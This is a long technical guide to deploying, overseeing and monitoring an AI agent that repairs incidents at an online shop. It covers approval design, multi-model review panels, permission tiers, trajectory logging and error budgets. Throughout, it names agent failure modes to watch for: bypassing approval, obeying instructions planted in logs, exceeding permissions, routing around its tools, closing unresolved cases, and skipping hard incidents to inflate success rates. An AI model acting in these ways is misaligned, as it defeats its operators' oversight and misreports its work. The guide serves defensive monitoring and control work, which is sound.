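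Undo also fails when nobody knows whether the original action took place. UndoBench tests this by letting an action succeed and then dropping the reply. In its main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks without this fault. When the reply was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they had otherwise handled correctly. Agents that simply retried repeated the action in 53.3% of trials.

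Giving each request a unique identifier lowered this only to 45.4%, because only three of the twelve workflows used a target that recognised identifiers. Those three produced no duplicates. Keeping a local journal of the agent's actions helped less (51.7%), because it couldn't show whether the target had acted. The shop's team should therefore check what each target supports before calling an action reversible. Small models may recover less well than the shop's agent would, although Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models.

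### Asking a person

For an irreversible action, an obvious safeguard is to have an engineer approve it first. Because bypassing approval was the weakness its red team exploited most consistently, Microsoft recommends treating the approval step as a security control with its own design:

- Ordinary code decides when to ask, so the request doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
- The less reversible an action is and the larger its blast radius, the stricter the approval.
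- The software splits a combined request into its separate actions.
- It writes the summary from the actual tool calls instead of using the agent's description.
- The team watches how often the agent asks, because people who get many requests stop reading them.

In the shop, a request might look like this (invented):

```
Service        payment, production
Commands       1. Change the cache limit from "none" to 2 GB
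               2. Restart all 10 copies, two at a time
No undo for    requests in progress on each copy
Also affects   checkout, which calls payment
Evidence       memory graph, read 40 seconds ago
```

A program fills in every line from the tool calls, the inventory and the agent's log. The agent's own explanation appears below these facts and can't replace them. Both commands are shown on one screen because two steps that are harmless separately can together make a harmful change.

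Approval takes time. In their model, He and Yu assume that half of all requests wait at least 12 minutes and one in twenty at least 45, but they didn't measure these waits. With a 99.99% target, a single 12-minute wait during an outage would use up nearly three months' error budget. If the agent proposed one change per alert, engineers would also get thirty requests a week, most of them routine.

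The shop should therefore ask for approval where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and let software handle small reversible changes. An unanswered request should count as refused. An engineer at three in the morning may still approve a plausible mistake, so the shop needs the narrow token even with approval in place.

### Asking several models

A panel of language models can respond in seconds. He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA), published in June 2026, works like this:

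1. The agent submits the proposed change, the conditions that must stay true (such as "at least one restorable backup exists") and a signed record of the evidence it used.
2. Software scores the possible consequences and selects two, four or seven reviewers. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor.
3. Each reviewer works in isolation, without permission to change anything, and signs its vote.
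4. Software adds up the approvals, weighting each by the reviewer's record and its calibrated confidence. Riskier changes need a higher total, and a confident rejection from a critical role blocks the change.
5. A separate gate checks the votes and carries out the change. The agent and the reviewers have no credentials for doing so.

Each vote applies only to one exact change and one state of the system, so the approval is void if the system changes in the meantime. The shop could use the same rule for its engineers' approvals.

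The consequence score R runs from 0 to 1:

R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)  
R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU)

B is the blast radius, P the level of privilege, I irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data and U the uncertainty of the evidence. The three Greek letters are weights between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum avoids one problem of the risk priority number, because a low score for data sensitivity can't offset a high one for irreversibility. In an invented example, the agent proposes removing copies of a service, with B = 0.25, P = 0.4 and I = D = 0. With fresh metrics, R is 0.10. If old metrics raise U to 0.8 and η is 0.5, R rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the change may need more reviewers.

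He and Yu tested SQA on synthetic proposals for changes to Kubernetes, databases and access rights:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers with the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Median review times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, and the riskiest changes cost about eight cents each to review. At thirty proposals a week, rejecting 3.1% of safe changes would send about one safe repair a week to an engineer.

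The 0.3% rate is uncertain. It corresponds to about two unsafe approvals in 600 trials, but these trials covered only 120 unsafe scenarios, each tested five times. Even with no unsafe approvals, 120 independent scenarios would only support a rate below 2.5%, and many of these scenarios share a template, so they are not fully independent. He and Yu also excluded ambiguous cases from the main results. These cases lacked important telemetry, as real incidents often do.

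The comparison with the single-model panel isn't quite fair either. That panel used only a compact model, while SQA could also use two frontier models, so better reviewers may explain part of the gap. When He and Yu removed only SQA's diversity requirements, unsafe approvals rose to 6.9%. That result is probably a better measure of how much diversity helps.

The panel approves more unsafe changes when its reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. He and Yu resampled the recorded votes to simulate different correlations between the reviewers' failures. SQA approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when failures were independent, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% when reviewers always failed together. SQA selects reviewers by comparing them in pairs, so it can miss a weakness that appears only when three or more fail at once. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different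 providers often make the same mistakes, so the shop should probably measure the correlation on its own cases.

The shop should keep its own fixed rules despite the poor result for fixed rules. The rules that performed poorly used only the structured request, whereas the shop's rollback check reads the current data format from the database. A panel is most useful for configuration edits, where the team can't write a rule for every setting and combination. It should run after the fixed rules, so that its votes can't authorise deleting a volume.

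### Matching authority to evidence

The team now has to decide which tools the agent may use without a person. Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for such a decision from E0 to E4. The last column gives the shop's evidence (invented):

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it supports | The shop's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept | The design is feasible | The original plan |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | Comparisons of accuracy, but not behaviour in natural failures | Fault injection and twenty recreated incidents |
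| E2 | A replay of production incidents | Performance on a realistic mix of cases, with the benefit of hindsight | Forty recorded incidents |
| E3 | A deployment, user study or shadow trial | People can use the system, but outcomes may not have improved | Six weeks in shadow mode |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Effects on recovery, including harm | None |

A related ladder orders the settings by how much the agent can do and how much it can damage. From lowest to highest, the rungs are static data, replay, a sandbox, shadow mode (in which the agent works on live incidents without changing anything) and a canary (a release to a small part of production). Claims may not extend beyond the highest rung the team has tested. Grades and rungs don't match exactly. A sandbox is above replay because the agent can act there, but tests with injected faults still count only as E1.

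The grade applies only to the tested component. If a company uses an agent's log collector in production but has tested the agent's diagnoses only on old data, the diagnoses don't qualify as E3. Similarly, shadow mode shows what the agent would have done but not whether its repair would have worked, because the engineer's repair changes the system first.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems and found E3 evidence for twelve, mostly for advice or investigation. Only two of the 22 made changes, and of these Nissist reached E3 while STRATUS reached only E1. Evidence is scarcer for agents with more authority because testing a repair in production exposes customers to any errors in it.

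The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, a system that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Narya predates the current generation of agents. Its developers ran nine experiments in production, and its outcomes were compared over fifteen months. This was possible because Narya chose from a small set of actions whose results could be measured automatically. The comparison supports starting with a narrow set of actions, but it is weak evidence about whether a language model with four broad tools would be safe.

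Companies use newer agents in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that KRCA cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months and that XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, cutting the time to find a cause by 25.8%. For DualLane, in use for over a year, the reported figure for agent-induced errors was 7.1%. All these figures come from the operators themselves. Faster diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely make the repair.

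The shop could produce E4 evidence by randomly assigning alerts to the agent or an engineer. Suppose engineers fix 80% of cases within the target time and the team wants to detect an improvement to 90%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196

alerts. At thirty a week, the comparison would take about 13 weeks. If it covered only the six alerts a week that call for scaling, it would take more than a year. Rare disasters would need far longer, which is why the shop has to prevent them with permissions instead of waiting for statistics.

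### The shop's release decision

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Adding copies of the catalogue service fits well. The team might therefore grant these permissions (invented):

| Action | Authority | Conditions enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Read metrics, logs and traces | L2, investigates | Read-only access, a query budget and no delivery notes in the logs |
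| Add copies of the catalogue | L4, acts alone | At most 12 copies, metrics under two minutes old, enough free database connections, one change every ten minutes |
| Scale in any other way | L3, with approval | At least three copies, or ten during a sale |
| Restart a service | L3, with approval | A failed health check and at most two restarts an hour |
| Roll back a release | L3, with approval | The data-format check and a lock on the service |
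| Edit configuration | L1, advises | No write access |
| Delete a volume | None | No account that the agent can use has the right |

Before release, someone other than the agent's developer tries to break each limit with the agent's own token, restores the orders from the isolated copy, and tests the stop switch. The team also answers the six questions that Zhao and colleagues set for any increase in authority:

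1. Which systems and time periods does the evidence for each claim cover?
2. Which tools can the agent call?
3. Which calls change something?
4. How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to act?
5. What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Which rung of the ladder supports the requested authority?

The shop used shadow mode to answer the last question. In six weeks and 180 alerts, the agent never proposed a forbidden change. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or one forbidden proposal every two weeks. The shop can accept that rate only because software will reject any such proposal. Shadow mode alone doesn't show that letting the agent add copies of the catalogue without approval improves outcomes, so the first release is a 13-week canary limited to that change.

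Several risks remain. An engineer may approve a wrong repair, or the agent may close a case before the fault is fixed. Text planted in a log may distort a diagnosis even if it can't trigger a deletion. Extra catalogue copies may slow the database for a few minutes before the script removes them. For each risk, the release document should specify the largest loss the shop accepts, such as ten minutes of slow checkout, and who will deal with it.

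Three people sign the permission to release the agent. The platform engineer confirms that the limits passed their tests, and the head of the on-call team confirms that the engineers can handle the approval requests. The manager responsible for the shop's sales accepts the remaining risks, because the sales department would bear the loss. The agent's developer supplies the evidence but doesn't sign. The permission expires after the 13 weeks unless all three signatories renew it.

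Zhao and colleagues would reverse a promotion after any material change in the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use. The shop returns its agent to shadow mode after a new language model, an edited tool description, a new permission or a loss of telemetry, and keeps it there until it passes the tests again. The shop does the same if the agent attempts a forbidden action, even one the provider rejected, or if an undo fails. The on-call engineer can withdraw the agent's write permissions at any time with a script. The script works directly with the cloud provider because a switch on the shop's internal network could fail in the same outage as the agent.

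The engineers then have to take over all thirty alerts a week. Zhao and colleagues warn that people lose routine practice when automation does the work, so the shop should keep giving its engineers some alerts to handle without the agent. The random assignment during the canary does this for 13 weeks, and the shop should keep doing it after the canary ends.

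## What to record and measure while the agent runs

The canary can justify renewing the agent's permission only if the team can tell good repairs from bad ones, and they can't do that from the usual measures for an online service, such as uptime, latency and error rate. Suppose the catalogue slows down and the agent adds four copies of it. The agent is available, it responds within forty seconds, and all eight of its tool calls return a success code. The alert clears. But the slowdown came from one resource-heavy type of search, and the extra copies now send more of these searches to a database that checkout also uses. This leaves the shop worse off than before, because checkout becomes slower, but it doesn't return errors, so the script that reverses harmful changes doesn't react.

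Error rates are also of little use in practice for telling failed tasks from successful ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents that operate the business platform ServiceNow, almost entirely through API requests. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of request errors, because the agents usually recovered from them. The number of calls was more informative, since failed tasks were more likely than successful ones to have almost no calls or more than thirty.

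*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. Operational monitoring covers whether the service runs consistently, and includes uptime and latency. The other five cover whether the system still works as intended, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. The report describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent", so operators have to choose their own measures and check that they work.

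### A record of each trajectory

All these measures depend on the trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed, did and checked during one task. For the catalogue case, it might contain the following (all details are invented):

| What to record | Example | What the team can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model requested and the model that answered, prompt 14, tool definitions 9, the runbook of 3 March | Whether a change in behaviour followed a change in the agent |
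| Inputs | Delay of 2.1 seconds, measured at 14:21:30 and read at 14:22:05; 1,000 of 8,200 matching log lines | Whether the evidence was old or incomplete |
| Calls | The exact command, its identifier and the full reply | Whether the request was wrong or the tool failed |
| Permissions | The agent's account, and the rule that allowed the request | Whether a limit worked, or nothing tested it |
| Approvals | None needed; otherwise the engineer, the commands shown and the time taken | Whether someone approved this exact change |
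| State before and after | Six copies, then ten; delays and errors for every service | What the change really did |
| Ending | "Resolved", the stated cause and the reason for stopping | Whether the agent's claim matches the state |

Each input needs two timestamps, one for when it was measured and one for when the agent read it, because a metric can already be twenty minutes old when the agent reads it. The program that carries out the tool calls should write the record to storage that the agent can't change, and a separate script should read the system's state. The team should also store the agent's explanations, but label them as claims. Zhao and colleagues want a trajectory to distinguish observed facts, inferences with their uncertainty, proposed tests, and contracts for actions, which specify the permitted change and what counts as success.

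This much detail is necessary because one symptom can have several causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a tool call may fail because the agent supplied a wrong argument, because the outside service was unavailable, or because the reply was malformed and nothing on the agent's side checked it. Each cause needs a different remedy. The paper therefore labels every failure by the stage at which it occurred, the ability involved, the mechanism, and who or what was mainly responsible. If the shop stored only "tool call failed", nobody could identify the mechanism or who or what was mainly responsible.

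### Tracing standards

Engineers already trace customers' requests through the shop as a series of spans. A span covers one operation and has a start, an end and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry is extending this to language models with semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and attributes. These shared names let different monitoring products read the same trace.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the repository marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention a stable version. Adoption was "uneven" in May, according to a talk announcement from Observability Summit North America (2026).

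Changes to an unfinished standard can break monitoring. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes between versions, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. A dashboard that searches for the old name would find nothing and might display zero problems. Two components can also use different names at the same time, because OpenTelemetry advises that existing software keep sending the old names until an operator opts in to the new ones. The shop should store the version of the conventions with every trace and test its dashboards after each upgrade.

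Following the conventions doesn't guarantee a complete trajectory either, because a trace can comply fully and still omit everything the agent read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the version from before the move, requires only two of these attributes in every span for calling an agent, the operation and the provider. Software should add the agent's version if it is available. The agent's instructions and the messages it received are optional, and an operator has to switch on their recording.

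llmmas-otel, the fault-injection tool that Seyedghorban and colleagues published in August 2026, also records traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Developers mark a few points in their existing program, and the tool creates nested spans. For the alert agent, the result might look like this:

```
session: alert 2107, slow catalogue
├─ segment 1: diagnosis
│  ├─ agent step 1
│  │  ├─ model call
│  │  └─ tool call: read metrics
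│  └─ agent step 2
│     ├─ model call
│     └─ tool call: read logs
└─ segment 2: repair
   └─ agent step 3
      ├─ model call
      └─ tool call: scale catalogue from 6 to 10
```

If several agents work together, additional spans link each message sent to the message received. The tracing tool can store a short preview of each prompt, tool argument and message, along with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text. Identical prompts have the same hash, so the team can tell whether a prompt changed, but nobody can read the prompt from its hash. If an attacker's instruction came after the preview, the trace would not contain it.

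The main attributes record who acted, in which phase, and with which model and tool. The shop would have to add its own attributes for permissions, approvals, and the state before and after each action. The tracing tool doesn't compare runs or rank likely causes, so engineers have to inspect the traces themselves.

### Four families of measures

Zhao and colleagues note that no single accuracy figure covers an incident from detection to repair. The shop can sort its measures into four groups. The time limits in the table are illustrative. A "case" is one alert on which the agent starts work.

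| Family | Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Verified recovery | Cases that pass every check on the system ÷ eligible alerts |
| | Recurrence | Recoveries after which the same fault returns within seven days ÷ recoveries at least seven days old |
| | Harm to other services | Changes after which a healthy service misses its target within 30 minutes ÷ all changes |
| Evidence | Traceable claims | Factual claims in the closing report that match a stored reply ÷ all factual claims in it |
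| | Unused evidence | Cases in which the agent read a decisive fact and ignored it ÷ cases reviewed |
| | Missing evidence | Cases in which it never looked up a necessary fact ÷ cases reviewed |
| Trajectory | Invalid calls | Calls with a wrong format or a nonexistent target ÷ all calls |
| | Loops | Cases with three identical calls and identical replies ÷ all cases |
| | Cost | Cost of all cases, including failures ÷ verified recoveries |
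| | Stopping | Cases closed before the checks pass, and cases cut off by a limit, each ÷ all cases |
| Safety and human factors | Denied actions | Requests that software or an engineer refused, per 100 cases and by type |
| | Out-of-scope actions | Changes to services the incident didn't affect ÷ all changes |
| | Rollbacks | Changes undone ÷ all changes, with failed undos listed separately |
| | Takeovers | Cases an engineer takes over ÷ all cases, split by whether the agent asked |
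| | Review time | Median time from opening a request to deciding, and the share of approvals given within 15 seconds |

A recovery counts as verified when a script confirms that the affected service has met its target for thirty minutes, its queues are back to normal, and no other service has become worse. The catalogue case would fail this check because checkout became worse. A recovery would still pass if the fault returned days later, so the team also needs the recurrence rate. That rate excludes recoveries less than seven days old, because their faults have had less time to return.

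Some harm to other services will follow the agent's changes only by coincidence. For example, a payment provider may happen to slow down twenty minutes after the agent adds catalogue copies. Randomly assigning alerts to the agent or to engineers during the canary helps account for this, since such coincidences should follow engineers' changes about as often as the agent's.

To check whether claims are traceable, a program can compare a fact such as "memory rose from 2 to 6 GB between 14:00 and 14:20" with the stored reply. A person has to review an inference such as "the new release caused the rise", because it can be wrong even if every figure in the report is correct. The two measures of neglected evidence are separate because the failures have different remedies. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, notes that a model that never calls a necessary tool can look similar to one that calls it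 but ignores the result if a test scores only the final answer. A required checklist might help the first model, but the second has already retrieved the evidence.

After a repair, the agent should keep checking the error rate, and identical replies then suggest that the repair is holding. The count of repeated calls used to detect loops should therefore exclude planned checks. SRE-Marathon's intervention risk includes out-of-scope actions, but the shop counts denied requests separately.

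Several measures are ambiguous on their own. Few rollbacks may mean that the agent's changes are good or that nobody notices the bad ones. Short review times may mean that the requests are clear or that tired engineers no longer read them. If quickly approved changes need to be rolled back more often than others, it is more likely that engineers are not reading the requests.

### Incidents the agent skips

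An agent can raise its success rate by leaving the hard incidents to someone else. During the thirteen weeks of the canary, about 195 alerts go to the agent. Suppose 120 are routine and 75 are hard, and the team compares two versions of the agent on the same alerts (invented figures):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible alerts | 195 | 195 |
| Alerts attempted | 120 | 180 |
| Routine alerts: recovered / attempted | 108 / 120 | 108 / 120 |
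| Hard alerts: recovered / attempted | 0 / 0 | 36 / 60 |
| Success rate on attempted alerts | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate on eligible alerts | 55% | 74% |

Version B does just as well on routine alerts and also resolves 36 hard ones, yet its success rate on attempted alerts is ten points lower. The two rates are related by a simple formula:

recovered / eligible = (attempted / eligible) × (recovered / attempted)

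For version A, this is 0.615 × 0.90 = 0.55. The team should always report all three counts, separately for routine and hard alerts.

The team has to decide which alerts are eligible before the agent sees them, using a written rule such as "every alert for the four services". If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to exclude the agent's failures as unsuitable. An alert assigned to the agent must still count in the agent's group if an engineer finishes the job. Otherwise the hardest cases would drop out of the agent's group but not the engineers', making the comparison unfair.

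Version A may still be the better choice. Version B failed on 24 hard alerts, and if those attempts delayed an engineer by half an hour or made the problems worse, it would have been better to hand the alerts over immediately. Success rates don't measure delay or harm, so the team has to compare the harm and the time to recovery for both versions on the same alerts.

### When every call succeeds

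*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) explains how correct tool calls can together produce a wrong result. In its example, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

Their method is to write down two histories, one of what happened in the outside world and one of what the agent's software knows. In the second, the result of a call can be confirmed, failed or unknown. They then define eight anomalies, patterns in which the lasting effects don't fit the way the task ended. The first three start with an unknown result, the next three come from the order and structure of the task, and the last two involve someone else. The examples below are invented for the shop:

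| Anomaly | Example in the shop | Would a check of the final state find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no reply to "go back one release" and repeats it | Yes |
| Missing effect | It gets no reply to a scaling request, assumes success and closes the case | Yes |
| Orphaned compensation | It gets no reply to "add two copies" and sends "remove two copies" to be safe | Not always |
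| Uncompensated residue | It abandons a repair but leaves the release program switched off | Yes, if the check covers that program |
| Premature effect | It announces a repair to customers, and the engineer then refuses the repair | Not always |
| Contaminated speculation | It connects checkout to a temporary database, which another part of the repair removes | Yes |
| Conflicting effects | The agent and the release program change one service at once, and the last change wins | Not always |
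| Phantom compensation | It posts an outage notice by mistake and removes it, but customers have already gone elsewhere | No, the effect is outside the shop |

The orphaned compensation shows why checking the final state isn't enough. Suppose the catalogue starts with six copies, and the agent removes two without knowing whether its lost request to add two worked. If the request worked, the catalogue is back to six and the check passes. If it failed, the catalogue is left with four. The agent made the same guess both times, but the check catches it only when the guess is wrong. The team can find both cases in the trajectory by counting the changes the agent sent while the result of an earlier change to the same service was unknown.

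To avoid such guesses, the agent's software needs tools that can report whether an earlier request took effect. The Model Context Protocol has four optional labels for tools: read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, and in contact with outside systems. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the official registry. About 74% of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and labelled every one. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. Even a complete set of labels doesn't provide a way to look up a result or undo an action, so the shop has to build those functions into its own tools.

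The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the study can't show how often the anomalies occur. Their definitions also exclude poor decisions. If the agent restarts the payment service when it should roll back a release, the restart happens exactly once, as requested, and none of the eight anomalies applies. The shop therefore still needs to track the recurrence rate.

Silent failures also occur when the agent only reads data. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for calls that seem to succeed but return incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without any warning to the agent or the user. In their example, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent describes them as "the records". They confirmed 91 such failures in 15 biology tools. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrapper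 programs that connect those interfaces to the agent. Agents generally reported obvious problems such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut off. The researchers chose tools with suspected problems, so the count is weak evidence of how common these failures are elsewhere.

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that uses a language model to look for such errors in replies with a success code. The shop can catch many of them with ordinary code, which is cheaper and more predictable. Its log tool can return the number of matching lines along with the lines, and its metrics tool can reject any figure that lacks a unit or a recent timestamp.

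### Automated judges and human samples

Teams can use a script to count copies and measure delays, but not to judge whether the evidence supported a diagnosis or whether the agent was right to call an engineer. They often use another language model for those judgments. These model judges agreed closely with people in SREGym and in Riddell and colleagues' study, but those in *MAESTRO* often disagreed with each other, and the lenient reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* accepted most of the wrong code.

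High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the agent has handled 120 cases, and the judge accepts 100 diagnoses and flags 20 as unsupported. Engineers read all 20 flagged cases and a random 20 of the accepted ones (invented figures):

| Judge's verdict | Cases | Read by engineers | Really unsupported | Estimate for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
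| Accepted | 100 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The engineers read one in five of the accepted cases, so the two bad diagnoses they found represent about ten. By that estimate, the judge was wrong on 15 of the 120 cases, flagging five needlessly and missing ten, and right on 87.5%. But it missed 40% of the unsupported diagnoses, ten out of 25. The engineers would not have learned this if they had read only the flagged cases. The estimate is rough, because two in a sample of 20 could mean anywhere from 2 to about 29 among the 100 accepted cases.

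Singh and colleagues combined the two methods similarly. They used an AI agent to judge test runs on 63 tools, then two of the researchers checked 198 test cases for 15 of the tools by hand and repeated the calls. They published only the results that those two verified. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, so the shop has no accepted ratio to copy.

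The team should use scripts to check the state of the system, and let the judge sort the remaining cases for people to read. Like the model that reviews changes, the judge should get the stored evidence before it sees the agent's explanation. The judge also needs the same protection against planted instructions as the agent, since it reads the same logs. Engineers should read a random sample of accepted cases every week, without seeing the verdicts first.

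### Privacy and cost

A complete trajectory contains everything the agent read, which may include customers' addresses, internal passwords and access tokens. Hashing the text doesn't fully protect it because, for example, there are few enough possible phone numbers that someone could hash them all and look for a match. OpenTelemetry doesn't record messages by default, which protects privacy but omits the evidence that an investigation needs.

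The shop can remove known secrets and customer details before it writes the record. It can keep the remaining text for, say, ninety days in an encrypted store that only a few engineers can open. It can keep the versions, commands, approvals and state checks for longer. Automatic removal will miss some details, so the team should search a sample of records for any that remain.

Storage costs depend on how the shop saves the messages. Language models usually receive the whole conversation again at each call. If every call adds m kilobytes and the agent makes k calls, saving the full input each time takes

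m × k(k + 1) / 2

kilobytes, while saving only the new text takes m × k. With 5 kilobytes and 40 calls, that is 4,100 kilobytes or 200. At thirty alerts a week, either amount is negligible. A company with 10,000 alerts a day would store about 41 gigabytes a day or 2. People's time costs the shop more. Reading the 40 cases in the judge example would take about 13 hours at twenty minutes each.

A company that can't afford to keep everything should keep complete records of selected cases, and select them after they end. It should keep every case with a change, a refusal or a takeover, plus a random sample of the rest. Keeping only traces with errors, a common way to save money, would discard every silent failure. In its summary of the NIST report, the consultancy iason lists financial cost, privacy and logs scattered across different systems among the obstacles. The shop can make scattered logs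 less of a problem by putting the same case number on every call, approval and change in a case.

### A signal for each failure mode

The team can now give each of the most serious failure modes on its worksheet and checklist at least one signal, with the worst losses first (all entries are invented):

| Failure mode | Signal in the records |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes a volume or uses another permission it shouldn't have | Any request to delete, even a rejected one; any change by the agent's account that has no matching step in a trajectory |
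| It rolls back to a release that can't read the orders | A rejection by the format check; failed order reads after a rollback |
| It removes copies of checkout during a sale | A proposal based on metrics older than two minutes, or for fewer than ten copies |
| It sends a command to the wrong environment | The environment in the command differs from the one in the alert |
| It obeys text planted in a log | It targets a service or setting that appears in a log line but not in the alert, the runbook or the metrics |
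| It closes a case while the fault remains | A failed state check after closing; the same fault within seven days |
| An engineer approves a plausible but wrong change | An approval within 15 seconds; an approved change that someone later undoes |
| It restarts a healthy service | A restart request without a failed health check |

Most of these signals can appear before customers notice anything, and that early warning is essential for the deletion. The signals for planted text and quick approvals will often be false alarms, because a log line may be the first real clue and a simple request may take only ten seconds to approve. They justify having someone read the case, but they don't prove a failure.

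Comparing the cloud provider's audit log with the trajectories reveals changes that have no matching step. The agent may have found a way around its tools, someone else may be using its token, or the recording program may have stopped. If the recording program stopped, most of the other signals would disappear too, and the dashboard would look unusually good. The shop should therefore run the comparison every hour from a separate account. If a trajectory is missing, the agent should go back to shadow mode, as it does after any other loss of telemetry.

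## Setting alert thresholds and detecting deterioration

Most of the signals on the shop's list also appear occasionally when the agent is working well. For example, an engineer sometimes reverses a good change. The team therefore has to decide in advance how many bad changes it will tolerate in a month, how soon it wants to know when that limit is exceeded, and which permissions the agent will then lose.

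### An error budget for the agent's changes

Suppose business has grown since the canary and the agent now makes 2,000 changes a month, most of them small adjustments to the number of copies. The team sets an SLO that 99% of changes in any 30-day period must not need a person to reverse them. The error budget is the other 1%, or 20 reversals.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calls the speed at which a service uses up its budget, relative to the target, the burn rate:

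burn rate = observed share of bad changes / allowed share of bad changes

If engineers reverse six of 100 changes, the burn rate is 6% / 1% = 6, and a 30-day budget lasts five days.

A budget is useful only if people have agreed what happens when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model for an online game. If the service exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem. For the shop's agent, the threshold for a postmortem would be more than four reversals with the same cause. Halting changes is a bigger burden for the shop than for the game, because the agent's changes are repairs that engineers then have to make themselves.

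If only 20 of the 2,000 changes are rollbacks, every rollback could fail and the agent would still meet its pooled SLO. The team should set a separate limit for each risky tool, even one as simple as "investigate every reversed rollback". It should also count the changes that the automatic script reverses. Otherwise, a script that catches most of the agent's mistakes would make the agent look better than it is.

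### Short and long windows

The simplest alert compares the latest error rate with the target. Google's example is a service with a 99.9% target and an alert whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes. Such an alert could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Averaging over 36 hours avoids most of these alarms, but after a total outage the alert stays on for about 36 hours, long after engineers have fixed the problem.

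Google recommends alerting only when the burn rate exceeds the same threshold over both a long and a short window. The long window shows that the problem has used a significant part of the budget, and the short one, a twelfth as long, shows that it is still happening. The first three rows below are Google's suggested starting values, and the last two are invented for the shop.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
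|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |
| Shop: 4 reversals in 24 hours | At least one in the last 2 hours | 6 | 20% | Call an engineer |
| Shop: 10 reversals in 7 days | At least one in the last 14 hours | About 2 | 50% | Open a ticket for a working day |

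Google's values are designed for heavy traffic. The shop's agent makes about three changes an hour, so a single reversal would give a burn rate of about 36 for that hour and wake an engineer. Google describes the same problem for a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, where one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (The chapter gives the burn rate as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100.) The shop's longer windows react more slowly but cause fewer false alarms. If the true reversal rate is 1%, about one day in 200 will have four or more reversals.

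Google also suggests adding artificial traffic to a quiet service. For an agent, the team could recreate a few incidents in staging every day. It should count these separately from real incidents, because successes on artificial cases can hide failures on real ones.

### Losses with a budget of zero

In O'Reilly's extract from Google's book on reliability, the engineers call 100% reliability the wrong target for "basically everything" except pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users can't tell 99.999% availability from 100%, because their own laptops and networks fail more often than that. This reasoning applies to slow pages but not to deleted orders, which customers will notice.

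When the budget for a loss is zero, an alert on the loss itself comes too late, because the first event already exceeds the budget. Even a very small budget is hard to protect with such alerts. According to Google, a total outage uses up the monthly budget of a 99.999% target in 26 seconds, which is less time than many monitoring systems go between readings. Only the design of the system can provide that level of reliability.

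The USENIX article therefore recommends that teams watch for hazard states, such as the pending quota cut in 2021. A hazard state is a condition of the whole system, so every component can meet its SLO while the system is in one.

For the order records, the shop might check these conditions (all invented):

| Hazardous condition | How the team checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An account that the agent can use has the right to delete volumes | A query to the cloud provider every hour | Withdraw the agent's write permissions until someone removes the right |
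| Nobody has restored the isolated backup in the past 30 days | The date of the last successful restore | Block rollbacks and data conversions until a restore succeeds |
| The newest isolated copy is more than a day old | Its timestamp, every hour | Call the platform engineer |
| The seven-day hold is off, or its alert reaches nobody | Delete a test volume every week and wait for an engineer to confirm the alert | Call the platform engineer |
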